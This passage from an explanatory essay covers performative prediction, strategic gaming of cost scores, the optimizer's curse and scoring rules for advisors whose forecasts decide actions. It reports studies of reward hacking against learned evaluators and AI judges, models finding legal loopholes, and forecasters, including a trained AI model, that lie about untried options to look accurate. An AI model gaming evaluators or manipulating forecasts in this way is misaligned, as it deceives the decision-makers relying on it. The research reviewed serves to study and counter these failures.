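The firm can't discover any of this from the data it collects at the stable point. When it forecasts 0.5, half the start-ups survive. On those records, a forecast of 1 would have had an average squared error of 0.5, compared with 0.25 for the firm's own forecast. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data a model produces there never give a reason to change it. They divide a new model's performative risk into its loss on the current data, which developers reduce by learning, and the change in loss once the model has altered the data, which developers reduce by steering. For a switch from 0.5 to 1, the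 first part is 0.50 and the second is −0.30, so the performative risk is 0.20.

The benefit depends on the direction and strength of the feedback. If raising the forecast by one point raises survival by s points, the expected squared error is

0.25 + (1 − 2s)(f − 0.5)²

When s is below one half, 0.5 is both the stable forecast and the most accurate one. This includes every self-defeating forecast, for which s is negative. The firm gains by making an extreme forecast only when s is above one half.

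That threshold applies because the example is symmetrical. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin that is biased from the start, so even weak feedback rewards some exaggeration. Suppose a forecast of f makes the chance of heads 0.6 + 0.3(f − 0.5). The stable forecast is about 0.64. The optimal forecast is 0.75, although heads then comes up only 67.5 percent of the time. Squared error falls only slightly, from 0.230 to 0.225, but a forecaster judged solely on squared error would still choose 0.75.

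Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models are fairly close together when the loss is well behaved and the data respond only mildly. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) emphasize in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that the gap can be large when the data respond more strongly. They looked for conditions under which the performative risk is convex, or bowl-shaped, because a developer can then find the lowest point by repeatedly moving downhill. A convex loss does not guarantee a convex performative risk. Squared error is convex on any fixed data, but in the start-up example the performative risk is a hill with the stable forecast at its top.

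### How much a forecaster can steer

The rating firm can profit from steering only because so many people act on its forecasts. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a way to measure such influence. For each action a firm could take, such as deploying a different predictive model, they compare people's current data with what their data would be under that action, and average the difference over everyone. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages.

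If the rating firm now forecasts 0.5, it can move the survival rate by at most 30 percentage points, to 80 or 20 percent. Its performative power over the survival rate is therefore 0.3. A blogger with a dozen readers would have almost no performative power, even with the same data and forecasting method.

Hardt and colleagues were mainly interested in digital platforms. A video platform can learn what viewers like, or it can reward creators for making more uniform videos, whose popularity is easier to predict. They proved that a firm's power limits its gains from the second strategy, so a firm with little power does nearly as well by fitting the data it has. In their model, a monopoly can have great power because people will put up with burdens as large as the value they get from the service. Its power is greatest if it can treat each user differently. If two firms offer perfect substitutes,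 their power can fall to zero.

The model describes firms and their customers, so it applies to official forecasters only by analogy. The analogy suggests that the OBR has more power because it has no official rival. But a competing forecaster would reduce that power only if its figures counted under the fiscal rules.

Researchers can use this measure without a full model of the market. If they can estimate the effect of any one action, they know the firm's power is at least that large. For platforms, Hardt and colleagues suggest using the effect of an item's position on the screen, which other researchers have already studied.

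Estimating the effect of forecasts is harder, because forecasters don't normally issue different forecasts for similar cases. If the rating firm has always published 0.5, its records show that half the start-ups survived, whether forecasts had a strong effect on survival or none. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proved that even a complete record of past predictions is generally not enough to estimate their effect if a fixed rule produced them from people's features, because any difference in outcomes might come from the features instead.

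"Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions" identifies three situations in which researchers can separate a prediction's effect on the outcome from the effect of the features it was based on. The predictions may include some randomness, the model may be more complicated than the real relationship between features and outcomes, or the predictions may come in a few distinct categories. In the last case, two almost identical people can fall on opposite sides of a cutoff and receive different predictions. An official forecaster could hardly randomize its budget forecasts, but it might learn something from rounding or cutoffs. All three approaches require a record of the predictions, which many organizations don't keep when they store data for training.

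### Calibrated forecasts are always possible

Simon's argument doesn't tell a forecaster how to find the forecast that comes true, and it fails when a small change in the forecast can abruptly change how people react. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) largely solves both problems. It proves that when forecasts affect outcomes but not the features the forecaster uses, the forecaster can efficiently find calibrated forecasts however people react. The outcome only has to lie within a known range.

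The method borrows algorithms from a harder problem, in which an opponent sees each forecast before choosing the outcome. These algorithms track past errors and set each new forecast so that the errors tend to cancel out. The forecaster runs one of these algorithms for n rounds on real cases, then makes each later forecast with a rule picked at random from those rounds. The calibration error falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many rounds roughly halve it. The forecaster can also require calibration within many groups at once, such as start-ups of different sizes.

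Choosing the forecast at random is essential when a small change in the forecast can make the event's probability jump. In Perdomo's example, the probability is 0.01 above the forecast for forecasts up to 0.5 and 0.01 below it for higher ones, so no single forecast equals the resulting probability. But if the forecaster switches at random between 0.5 and a number very slightly higher, the average forecast matches the average outcome.

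The same trick would work for the chancellor who reacts to any forecast shortfall. The forecaster could publish a tiny shortfall two times in seven and exactly zero the rest of the time, and both the forecasts and the results would average about zero. No finance ministry could plan with such forecasts, since the result would always be either £10 billion of headroom or a £4 billion shortfall.

More generally, Perdomo proves that when an event either happens or doesn't, forecasts calibrated in this way are also performatively stable, so they can be as inaccurate as any other stable forecast. In the example with the 0.01 gap, the calibrated forecasts have a squared error of about 0.25, the worst possible in that setting, while a forecast of 0 or 1 has a squared error of 0.01. Someone looking at the calibrated forecaster's record would see an honest forecaster and an unpredictable event, although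 the event is unpredictable only because of the published forecasts.

Perdomo concludes that calibrated forecasts are often undesirable, which is correct by the standard of accuracy. But accuracy is a poor reason to publish a forecast of 0 that ruins most of the start-ups. Choosing among forecasts that lead to different outcomes requires deciding which outcome is better, and neither calibration nor squared error includes that judgment. Perdomo notes that developers can add a preference about outcomes to the loss function. This makes the choice explicit, but the resulting number is then partly a policy choice, not just a forecast.

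### What the field can and cannot do

Researchers disagree about whether forecasters should use this influence. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes two positions set out by Khosrowi. On the "appraisal" view, influence can be good, and forecasters may use it for good ends. On the "mitigation" view, forecasters should anticipate how people will react to a forecast and correct for it. Khosrowi finds both unsatisfactory, because following the first can damage a model's credibility and following the second can mean giving up real benefits.

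The review gives two medical examples. A hospital that predicts a high risk of readmission may arrange extra care that keeps the patient healthy, which makes the prediction wrong. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw treatment, and the patient's death then makes the prediction look accurate. A model retrained on either hospital's records, without data on how the patients were treated, would misjudge the risk for similar patients.

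Finding performatively optimal models remains difficult. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), explains that developers can test whether a model is stable by using it, collecting the resulting data and checking whether any other model fits those data better. To confirm that the model is optimal, they would have to know how well every other model would perform on the data that its own use would produce. They can do this on a computer if they can write a good simulation of people's reactions. Otherwise they have to try models on real people.

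The theorems are sound, but applying them requires knowing how people react. When Perdomo and colleagues tested their original framework, they started with real data but had to model people's reactions. The basic version also assumes that the environment has no memory, so a model has the same effect the tenth time someone uses it as the first. In the start-up example, investors who read a forecast of 1 every year and watched a fifth of the companies fail would eventually stop believing it. The 0.6 in the formula would shrink, and so would the benefit of exaggerating. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe newer versions of the framework that allow for memory.

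These models don't explain which proposals drafters will invent or abandon once they know how a forecaster works. In principle, D(θ) can represent any change in the data, including changes people make deliberately to get a more favorable forecast, but researchers have to specify those changes before they can calculate anything.

Performative risk can fall when the decision-maker has fewer options, because it averages the forecaster's loss only over the cases that arise. Suppose drafters would normally put forward 50 familiar proposals, with an average loss of 0.05, and 50 unusual ones that are harder to forecast, with an average loss of 0.25, so the overall average is 0.15. If the forecaster's conventions discourage drafters from writing the unusual proposals, the average loss falls to 0.05, but the decision-maker has half as many options.

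## Theory of gaming: when options are adjusted to the forecaster

Models of performative prediction require researchers to specify how people react to a forecast. Strategic classification, a slightly older line of work, derives those reactions from what people want and how much money or effort each change would take. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gave this work its standard form and illustrated it with school admissions. Children tend to do better at school if their parents own many books, so an admissions office could use the number of books at home to predict success. But parents who learn of this can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

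The model is a game between an assessor and applicants. The assessor moves first and publishes a rule that accepts some applicants and rejects others. Each applicant who would be rejected finds the cheapest change that would lead to acceptance, and makes it if it costs less than acceptance is worth. The assessor knows what changes cost, so it can work out how applicants would respond to any rule before it chooses one. If x stands for an applicant's original features, Δ(x) for the features after the change, f for the published rule and h for the correct decision, the assessor looks for the rule that maximizes

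Pr[f(Δ(x)) = h(x)]

This is the chance that an applicant gets the decision that his or her original features deserved.

When applicants can buy a better result, the best rule is to set a higher bar. Suppose the school should admit children from homes with more than 100 books, and a place is worth the price of 40 books to every family. If the school asks for 140 books, only families that started with more than 100 will find it worthwhile to reach the bar. But a family with 110 books now has to buy 30 more. Hardt and colleagues proved that an assessor can efficiently learn a nearly optimal rule of this kind from examples. When costs follow a less regular pattern, even getting close to the best rule can be NP-hard, which means no known method is fast in every large case.

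### A drafter facing a cost ceiling

In the same game, a sponsor needs a good score. Suppose Congress passes any bill that scores at $100 billion or less, and passage is worth 20 points to each sponsor. A sponsor who cuts benefits by $1 billion loses 1 point through lost support. A sponsor who postpones $1 billion of payments until just after the budget window loses only half a point, and the government still pays the money. Bills B and E contain no payments that the sponsor could postpone.

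| Bill | Real cost at first | What the sponsor does | Cost to the sponsor | Final score | Final real cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $95 billion | Nothing | 0 points | $95 billion | $95 billion |
| B | $110 billion | Cuts $10 billion | 10 points | $100 billion | $100 billion |
| C | $110 billion | Postpones $10 billion | 5 points | $100 billion | $110 billion |
| D | $130 billion | Postpones $30 billion | 15 points | $100 billion | $130 billion |
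| E | $130 billion | Gives up, since a cut would cost 30 points | 0 points | $130 billion | Does not pass |

Congress passes four bills with a combined score of $395 billion and a combined real cost of $435 billion. B's sponsor made a real saving, while the sponsors of C and D only moved costs out of the score. All three bills score exactly $100 billion, so nobody can tell from the score alone which one contains the real saving.

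An assessor who foresaw this could lower the ceiling. A sponsor will postpone at most $40 billion, because beyond that the effort outweighs the value of passing the bill. With a ceiling of $60 billion, the sponsors of C and D give up. B's sponsor also gives up, because cutting $50 billion would mean losing 50 points. A's sponsor can still pass the bill by postponing $35 billion.

The lower ceiling is perfect by the formula's standard, since Congress passes only the one bill that originally cost less than $100 billion. But it also forces the sponsor of an affordable bill to game the score, and it eliminates the only real saving in the example. The formula leaves out that loss because it compares each decision with the original bill and assumes that every change merely hides the bill's true cost.

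### Gaming and improvement

In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019) treated the distinction between gaming and improvement as a question of cause and effect. Their example is a software company that favors applicants who contribute to open-source projects. The company's rule encourages improvement if contributing makes people better engineers, but extra contributions are gaming if good engineers merely tend to contribute more. Records of who contributes and who is skilled may fit both explanations equally well.

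Miller and colleagues proved that designing rules that encourage improvement is at least as hard as working out which features cause which. A scorekeeper that wants to credit only real savings therefore has to know what each kind of provision will do, and clever conventions can't replace that knowledge.

A rule can encourage improvement even if it relies on a feature that has no effect of its own. A test score does not cause knowledge, but students will learn if studying is the easiest way to raise it. For the same reason, the $100 billion ceiling worked on bill B, whose sponsor could lower the score only by lowering the cost.

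Miller and colleagues judge a rule by its average effect on everyone who faces it, which is a lenient test. In the example, the $100 billion ceiling led sponsors to lower their scores by $50 billion and their real costs by $10 billion. Because real costs fell on average, the ceiling counts as encouraging improvement, even though four-fifths of the apparent saving was gaming.

Gaming can also help the assessor learn. *Gaming Helps! Learning from Strategic Interactions in Natural Dynamics* (2020) considers an assessor who does not know which features matter and finds out by watching what happens after people change them. A budget office could learn this way only if it compared its estimates with results, and Joyce told Congress that CBO does not routinely do that.

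### Gaming by search

The sponsors of C and D knew the rule and meant to exploit it. A drafter can get the same result without meaning to, by writing many drafts and keeping the one with the lowest score. Suppose every draft would really cost $100 billion, and the forecaster's errors are independent, average zero and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of $20 billion. About two-thirds of scores are then within $20 billion of the true cost. Each score is right on average, but the lowest of several scores is, on average, below $100 billion.

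| Number of drafts | Average amount by which the lowest score is too low |
|---|---|
| 1 | $0 |
| 3 | $17 billion |
| 10 | $31 billion |
| 100 | $50 billion |
| 1,000 | $65 billion |
| 1,000,000 | $97 billion |

These figures are the standard deviation multiplied by the expected maximum of N draws from a standard bell curve. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the usual approximation for that maximum, √(2 ln N), which is too high for small N but shows why the error grows so slowly. The first ten drafts produce almost half the error that a thousand do.

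Smith and Winkler (2006) named the effect in decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Bidders at auctions suffer from a version of it called the winner's curse. Thaler (1988) describes 48 auctions of jars that were each worth $8. The bidders' average estimate was only $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, because the winner was usually someone who had badly overestimated the jar's value.

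A pass-or-fail rule creates a similar bias even with a single draft. A bill that costs $20 billion more than the ceiling has about a 16 percent chance of a score low enough to pass. When such bills pass, their scores are too low by an average of about $30.5 billion, based on a formula in Hu and Tang (2026), *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. Anyone who checked only enacted bills would conclude that the forecaster was biased, even though its errors across all bills averaged zero.

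Correlated errors reduce the effect of search. If the forecaster is too optimistic about interest rates, every draft may look cheaper by the same amount, which leaves their ranking unchanged. If the errors on any two drafts have a correlation of 0.75, the gap halves, to about $15 billion for ten drafts and $32 billion for a thousand. But the shared error remains and may still put the winner under the ceiling.

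Searching through drafts helps more when their real costs differ. Suppose real costs also vary, with a standard deviation of $20 billion. The best-scoring of 1,000 drafts will appear about $92 billion cheaper than the average draft. About half of that, $46 billion, will be real, so the drafter was right to search even though the score overstates the savings.

Smith and Winkler (2007), correcting their earlier figures, show that with three options, the disappointment from choosing the best-looking one shrinks quickly as the options differ more in value. If the options are equally good, the chosen one falls short of its forecast by 0.85 standard deviations of the forecast error on average. The shortfall drops to 0.54 if neighboring options differ by one standard deviation, and to 0.07 if they differ by three. The original paper gave 0.22 instead of 0.54.

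Search is most misleading when some drafts are harder to forecast than others. Suppose a drafter submits 50 familiar designs, with forecast errors of about $5 billion, and 50 unusual ones, with errors of about $20 billion. If all of them actually cost the same, the draft with the lowest forecast cost will almost always be an unusual one. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) analyzes a simple case in which a model recommends an option on which it has little data, and the promised gain is entirely illusory. Scoring conventions may discourage people from drafting unusual proposals, but a program that searches for the lowest score would tend to favor them, often because of forecast errors rather than real savings.

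### When an AI writes the drafts

CBO answers a few thousand informal requests a year from all of Congress. An AI that writes drafts could submit that many to an AI advisor in a short time. It would benefit from the advisor's random errors, as in the table, and would also be likely to find its rare flaws. If one draft in a thousand uses wording that makes the advisor overlook a cost, a drafter who submits ten drafts has about a 1 percent chance of including such wording, while a drafter who submits 5,000 has a chance of over 99 percent.

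Researchers have tested this kind of search on learned evaluators, which are models trained to score other models' work. In 2023, Gao and colleagues optimized answers to score well with such evaluators and found that real quality first rose and then stalled or fell. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, paying more attention to how well the evaluator was trained. They treated a large "gold" model's scores as the truth, used them to label pairs of answers, and trained much smaller evaluators on 600 to 300,000 of these pairs. They then used each evaluator to pick the highest-scoring of up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts.

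More training data raised the gold scores of the picks, but with sharply diminishing returns. The largest achievable gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take about a trillion. They conclude that the process closely resembles using noisy comparisons to choose among random draws from a bell curve, which supports using the simple arithmetic above. But the gold scores also came from a model, so the experiment could not detect flaws that this model shared with the small evaluators.

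An evaluator's high score for its own pick is poor evidence that it chose well. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026), three evaluators chose among up to 405 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. The standard evaluator scored its own picks higher than the other two scored theirs, but the gold model, which stood in for true quality, scored the standard evaluator's picks lowest.

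Hu and Tang measured the gap between promised and real gains when AI systems improve their own instructions. In one experiment they used GEPA, a program that rewrites a model's instructions, scores each version on a small set of test questions and returns the version with the highest score. They then checked that version on 600 questions that GEPA had never used. The table shows the averages when GEPA used 16 test questions.

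| Task and starting point | Gain on GEPA's own test | Gain on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Classifying questions, basic instructions | 38.8 points | 19.2 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests, basic instructions | 18.8 points | 1.2 points |
| School mathematics, basic instructions | 6.2 points | −0.9 points |
| Classifying questions, GEPA's earlier best | 25.0 points | 1.6 points |
| Sorting bank customers' requests, GEPA's earlier best | 25.0 points | 4.1 points |

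The exaggeration was worst where little real improvement was left to find, as expected from the arithmetic. With 256 test questions, the reported and real gains differed by at most about 3 points. However, GEPA did not find better instructions with the larger test, so the small test mostly distorted the reported gain rather than the choice of instructions. In simpler loops that Hu and Tang built, a larger test did improve the choice on one task, raising a small model's real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points.

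Those errors came from having too few questions, but an optimizer can also exploit an evaluator's fixed biases. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports that an AI judge gave heavy weight to certain keywords, so the optimizer began every explanation with a standard passage full of them. The explanations scored higher but were no more informative. After tuning on 15 cases, the judge agreed with the reference labels 80 percent of the time, but on the full set of 54 it agreed only 51.9 percent of the time.

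Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to legislation, in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*. They rebuilt 32 real systems of rules as simulations, leaving out amendments that had later closed loopholes, and trained a language model to get good outcomes under them. The instructions did not ask for loopholes. Whenever the model found one, the simulation added a rule against it. The model rediscovered 61 percent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. Sampling the same number of plans without training found 54 percent, so search alone was enough for most of the rediscoveries.

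The model may have read about some of these loopholes before the experiment, and another AI simulated the outcomes, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an AI would find a new loophole in a real law. The result on repairs is more useful for rule makers, because it shows that each new rule led the search to subtler loopholes instead of ending it.

### Keeping the rule secret

Hiding the rule can discourage gaming, but not reliably. A sponsor who does not know that payments after the window are not counted has no reason to postpone them. But in the paper that introduced strategic classification, Hardt and colleagues warned that "secrecy is not a robust solution," because rules leak and outsiders can infer them from decisions.

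Repeated queries make that inference much easier, and similar AI models may make it possible without any queries. In a test on 60 conference papers, *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) found that one automated rewrite raised AI reviewers' scores by an average of 0.45 points without adding any new science. The AI reviewers' scores correlated at 0.49 with one another but only 0.15 with human scores. If different AI models make similar mistakes, a drafter can practice on a public model before submitting to a secret one, and a second AI's opinion is a weak check on the first. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) found that rephrased abstracts got better AI reviews even when the people rewriting them did not know which model would review them.

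Secrecy also hurts applicants who guess wrong. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) simulated lending with data on 20,222 loan applications. The lender used a rule designed to withstand gaming by people who knew it. When applicants had to infer the rule from a few other people's results, the lender's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than with a published rule. With 4,096 results to learn from, it was still about 4 points lower. When applicants had few results to go on, the lender rejected about half the qualified applicants it would have approved under a published rule. It would have approved some of them on their original details, but they changed those details in the wrong direction.

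Ghalme and colleagues note that secrecy can sometimes improve accuracy, and their result depends on a lender that expects applicants to be well informed. But wrong guesses of this kind also do harm in practice, as when the Dutch party dropped a measure because it had misread CPB's rules.

*The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (Braverman and Garg, 2020) explores another approach, which is to publish the rule but make its outcome partly random. In the earlier example, suppose the chance of passage falls steadily from 100 percent for a bill that scores $75 billion to zero at $125 billion. Postponing $1 billion then raises the chance by 2 percentage points. The sponsor gains 0.4 points from the better chance but loses 0.5 from the delay, so nobody postpones anything and postponement doesn't distort the scores.

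The drawback is that a $95 billion bill passes only 60 percent of the time, while a $110 billion bill passes 30 percent of the time. Congress would also have to stick to these probabilities. Once the scores were accurate, it would do better to pass every bill under $100 billion and reject the rest. Sponsors who expected that would start postponing payments again.

People can also find fault with a published rule, an advantage of openness that these models leave out. Levy and Sarin could argue against the enforcement guidelines because the guidelines are in print. If the rule is secret, neither a sponsor with a bad score nor a voter can tell whether the score reflects a real cost or a mistake. Secrecy would also favor drafters who can afford thousands of queries, unless the advisor's operator limits the number of queries.

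These arguments favor openness for an official forecaster with written conventions. Openness is harder to achieve with an AI advisor, because its rule consists of billions of numbers that nobody can read as a list of conventions. Publishing those numbers would let a drafter's AI search for flaws without limit, but would not show a sponsor why a bill scored badly. Publishing the assumptions behind each estimate would help the sponsor more, provided the advisor actually used them.

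## Theory of honest advice: how to reward a forecaster whose forecast decides the action

An advisor's incentive to report its real estimates depends on how the decision-maker rewards it. The standard reward is a proper scoring rule, a formula that gives an honest forecast the best expected score, provided the forecast does not affect the outcome.

The best-known example is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 0.7 and reports f. The expected squared error is

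(f − 0.7)² + 0.21

As with the start-ups, the first part is the error from miscalibration, which is zero when f is 0.7. The remaining 0.21 (0.7 × 0.3) is the error from uncertainty.

Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and result, a forecaster who believed the probability of rain was 0.7 would expect a penalty of 0.42 for reporting it honestly, but only 0.30 for claiming that rain was certain.

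John McCarthy stated the condition about not affecting the outcome in 1956, when he assumed that neither the forecaster nor the client could influence the event (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*). A weather forecaster meets that condition, but an advisor doesn't if the forecast decides what the client does next.

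### When a lie about one option pays

Suppose a decision-maker has two options. Option A succeeds with probability 0.5 and option B with probability 0.1. The advisor knows these probabilities and reports a forecast for each option. The decision-maker takes the option with the higher forecast, sees whether it succeeds, and uses the Brier score to grade the advisor's forecast for that option alone, because nobody can observe whether the other option would have succeeded.

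| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Decision-maker takes | Advisor's expected squared error | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (honest) | 0.1 (honest) | A | 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.05 (false) | 0.1 (honest) | B | 0.09 | 10% |

The advisor does much better by lying about A. Over 100 decisions like this one, the decision-maker would have about 10 successes instead of 50. The advisor's record would still look excellent, because about 10 percent of the options taken would succeed, as it forecast, and its only false forecasts would be for options that the decision-maker never tried.

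An honest forecast of p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is highest at p = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1. The advisor therefore scores better by steering the decision-maker toward predictable options, including those that almost always fail. This does no harm when the better option is also more predictable, for example if option A succeeds 90 percent of the time and option B 50 percent.

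*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives a hospital example in which a forecaster can get a better expected score by lying. A patient has a 90 percent chance of dying without extra care and a 20 percent chance with it. Honest forecasts lead the hospital to provide the care, and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16. If the forecaster instead claims the risk would be above 90 percent with extra care, the hospital withholds it, and the expected error falls to 0.09.

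An AI model trained only to fit past records would not necessarily learn to do this, but Hudson lists several ways it could. The model might search for the forecast with the best expected score, or developers and customers might keep the models with the best track records. A model might also carry over what it learned from historical data to a setting where its forecasts change the result.

### The impossibility result

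A symmetric scoring rule measures accuracy without regard to which outcomes the decision-maker prefers. Suppose the decision-maker always takes the option with the best forecast and sees only that option's result. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no symmetric rule can then guarantee both that the decision-maker gets the best option and that the advisor does best by forecasting it honestly.

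Dropping symmetry still leaves forecasts about the other options unchecked, because no payment can depend on how an option would have turned out if the decision-maker never takes it. A small lie about such an option therefore doesn't reduce the advisor's payment. Boeken and colleagues also proved that when forecasts can influence the choice in arbitrary ways, ordinary scoring rules may reward false forecasts even for the option taken. This could happen if an honest forecast led the decision-maker to an unpredictable option and a slightly false one led to a predictable option.

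According to *Beyond Self-Resolution* (2026), the problem arises because advice changes the observation process. The known remedies therefore change how the decision-maker chooses, what the advisor earns, or which results count toward the score.

### Choosing at random

In *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014), the decision-maker chooses partly at random, giving every option at least a small probability. The decision-maker then divides the advisor's score by the probability it gave the option that was chosen.

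In the example, the decision-maker could take the better-looking option 99 percent of the time and the other option 1 percent of the time. When the less likely option is taken, its squared error is multiplied by 100. The small chance and the large weight cancel, so the advisor's expected penalty is the sum of the expected squared errors for both options, whichever one the forecasts favor. An honest advisor expects a total of 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34. Reporting 0.05 for A raises the total to about 0.54, because that lie now has a 1 percent chance of a very large penalty.

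Chen and colleagues compare this to a teaching assistant who has time to grade only one exam question. Students will study for the whole exam if any question might be graded and the questions less likely to be graded count for more. They also proved that a market can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about every option only if every option has some chance of being chosen. With a single expert, there are exceptions to this rule, but they are too rare to be useful.

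Randomizing seems to do little harm here, since it lowers the chance of success only from 50 to 49.6 percent. It would do much more harm if B were a dangerous operation or a ruinous law. The promise to randomize is also hard to believe, because once the forecasts are in, the decision-maker has every reason to take A. Hudson adds that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they choose, and that an AI model would need enormous amounts of training data to learn from very unlikely choices.

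*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) describes an approach that removes the need to randomize. The forecasters predict private evidence that the decision-maker has about the options, and she scores them against that evidence instead of the final result. For example, a city might run small pilot programs, keep the results private, and ask forecasters to predict them. The forecasters could not influence those results, so the city could always choose the program that looked best. But they would have reason to be honest only about the pilot results, which can be a poor guide to how the full program would perform.

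### Paying the advisor a share of the result

A decision-maker can also ask one expert for a recommendation and pay them a percentage of the profit, as Chen and colleagues suggest, rather than paying for accuracy alone. The expert then earns most by recommending whatever is best for the client.

Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Decision Scoring Rules* shows that the payments of this kind that also produce an honest forecast all amount to giving or selling the expert shares in the client's project. Suppose the client offers 100 shares, each paying $1 if the chosen option succeeds. The first costs 1 cent, the second 2 cents, and so on up to $1. The expert believes option A has a 50% chance of success and option B has a 10% chance. An expert who recommends A should buy 50 shares, since each is worth 50 cents on average. They cost $12.75 and return $25 on average, for an expected profit of $12.25.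 An expert who recommends B would buy only 10 and expect a profit of 45 cents. The expert therefore recommends A, and the number of shares bought reveals the forecast.

With two possible outcomes, this works like adding a bonus for success to the Brier score. For more than two, Oesterheld and Conitzer proved that no payment rule can both always favor the best recommendation and give the expert a strict incentive to report anything about that recommendation's results beyond their average value to the client. For example, the expert might report honestly that a project should earn $1 million on average but have no incentive to be honest about its risk of bankruptcy. Paying for that detail would again favor projects whose results are easy to predict.

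Boeken and colleagues found a partial way around this limit. If the client knows the minimum amount by which the best option beats every other, they can add an accuracy bonus too small to outweigh it. This bonus can make the expert honest about every detail of the recommended option. But a client rarely knows this minimum before getting advice, and the bonus must be tiny if two options are nearly equal.

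All these payments require the client to value the outcome. Hudson considers this a serious weakness for powerful AI systems, because people struggle to specify everything they care about and an outcome could change their values or their ability to report them. But the client doesn't need a complete formula in advance, because it only has to value the outcome that occurs. That is fairly easy for a company with a share price and much harder for a legislature whose members disagree about what counts as success.

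Oesterheld and Conitzer warn that a client who consults several experts should not let any of them bet against the project, because that expert would profit from its failure. An expert may also have a stake in the decision itself. A consultant, for example, might win a contract if the client chooses option B. Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) proposes payments that compensate experts for decisions they dislike. To set these payments, the client has to know what the expert stands to gain.

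### A contest between forecasters

Hudson keeps an ordinary accuracy score but uses two or more forecasters, and subtracts the average of the others' scores from each forecaster's score. With two forecasters, one's gain is the other's loss. A predictable option makes both more accurate by the same amount, so neither gains by steering the decision-maker toward it.

In Hudson's main version, the decision-maker judges each option by the most favorable forecast anyone gives for it. Suppose both forecasters report 0.05 for A and 0.1 for B. The decision-maker takes B, and the two scores cancel. If one forecaster switches to an honest 0.5 for A, the decision-maker takes A instead. The honest forecaster's expected squared error is then 0.25 and the other's is about 0.45, so the honest forecaster wins by about 0.20. If both are honest, neither can gain by changing a forecast.

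Hudson proved that this holds generally when all the forecasters know the true probabilities. Honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning no forecaster can gain by changing only their own report. In every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it, though forecasts for the other options can be somewhat wrong. Hudson also proved that, among symmetric scoring rules, only contests of this kind can work for every possible set of preferences, and concluded that AI systems are unlikely to have the right incentives by accident.

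The assumption that everyone knows the true probabilities is strong, and without it an expert can gain by lying. Chen and colleagues give an example in a market that pays each expert for improving on the previous forecast. A company is choosing between solar and wind power. The current forecast gives solar a two-thirds chance of making a profit and wind a two-fifths chance. The last expert agrees about wind but knows that solar's chance is only one-third. An honest correction leads the company to choose wind and earns the expert nothing, because the wind forecast was already right. If the expert corrects the solar forecast but also claims that wind has no chance, the company chooses solar and the expert expects to earn two-ninths of a point for the correction.

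Hudson's contest has a related weakness when forecasters make honest mistakes. If one of two forecasters wrongly believed that solar had a two-thirds chance, and both reported what they believed, the company would go by the more favorable forecast and choose solar, which is another case of the winner's curse. With two forecasters, the theorem still holds if the decision-maker averages their forecasts instead, but in this example the average would also favor solar.

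Hudson tested the contest in a small simulation with eight possible actions and eight possible outcomes. A randomly generated neural network set the probability of each outcome after each action. Hudson trained another model to forecast the outcomes and deliberately let it improve its score during training by influencing the simulated user's choice. Under ordinary scoring, the model's forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate, but its accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The user's results stopped improving when accuracy across all actions began to fall. With contest scoring, both kinds of accuracy and the user's results kept improving.

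In some runs the model competed against an identical copy of itself, and in others against a slightly altered version. Competing against the altered version was better at removing manipulation that a model had already learned, and it even worked better than retraining the model in a setting where forecasts could not affect the choice. These results are encouraging, but the simulated user chose partly at random, favoring better-looking actions, so the experiment did not directly test the theorem, which assumes the user always takes the best-looking action. The model and its altered version were also much more alike than two advisors from different companies would be.

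### Conditional forecasts and divergence

Under both randomization and Hudson's contest, the forecaster gives a separate forecast for each option. Boeken and colleagues use a simplified Covid-19 example to show why this is better than giving a single number. In the example, officials impose social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing prevents the outbreak, and without it there are many cases. A high forecast therefore leads to few cases and a low one to many, so any single number the forecaster gives is wrong.

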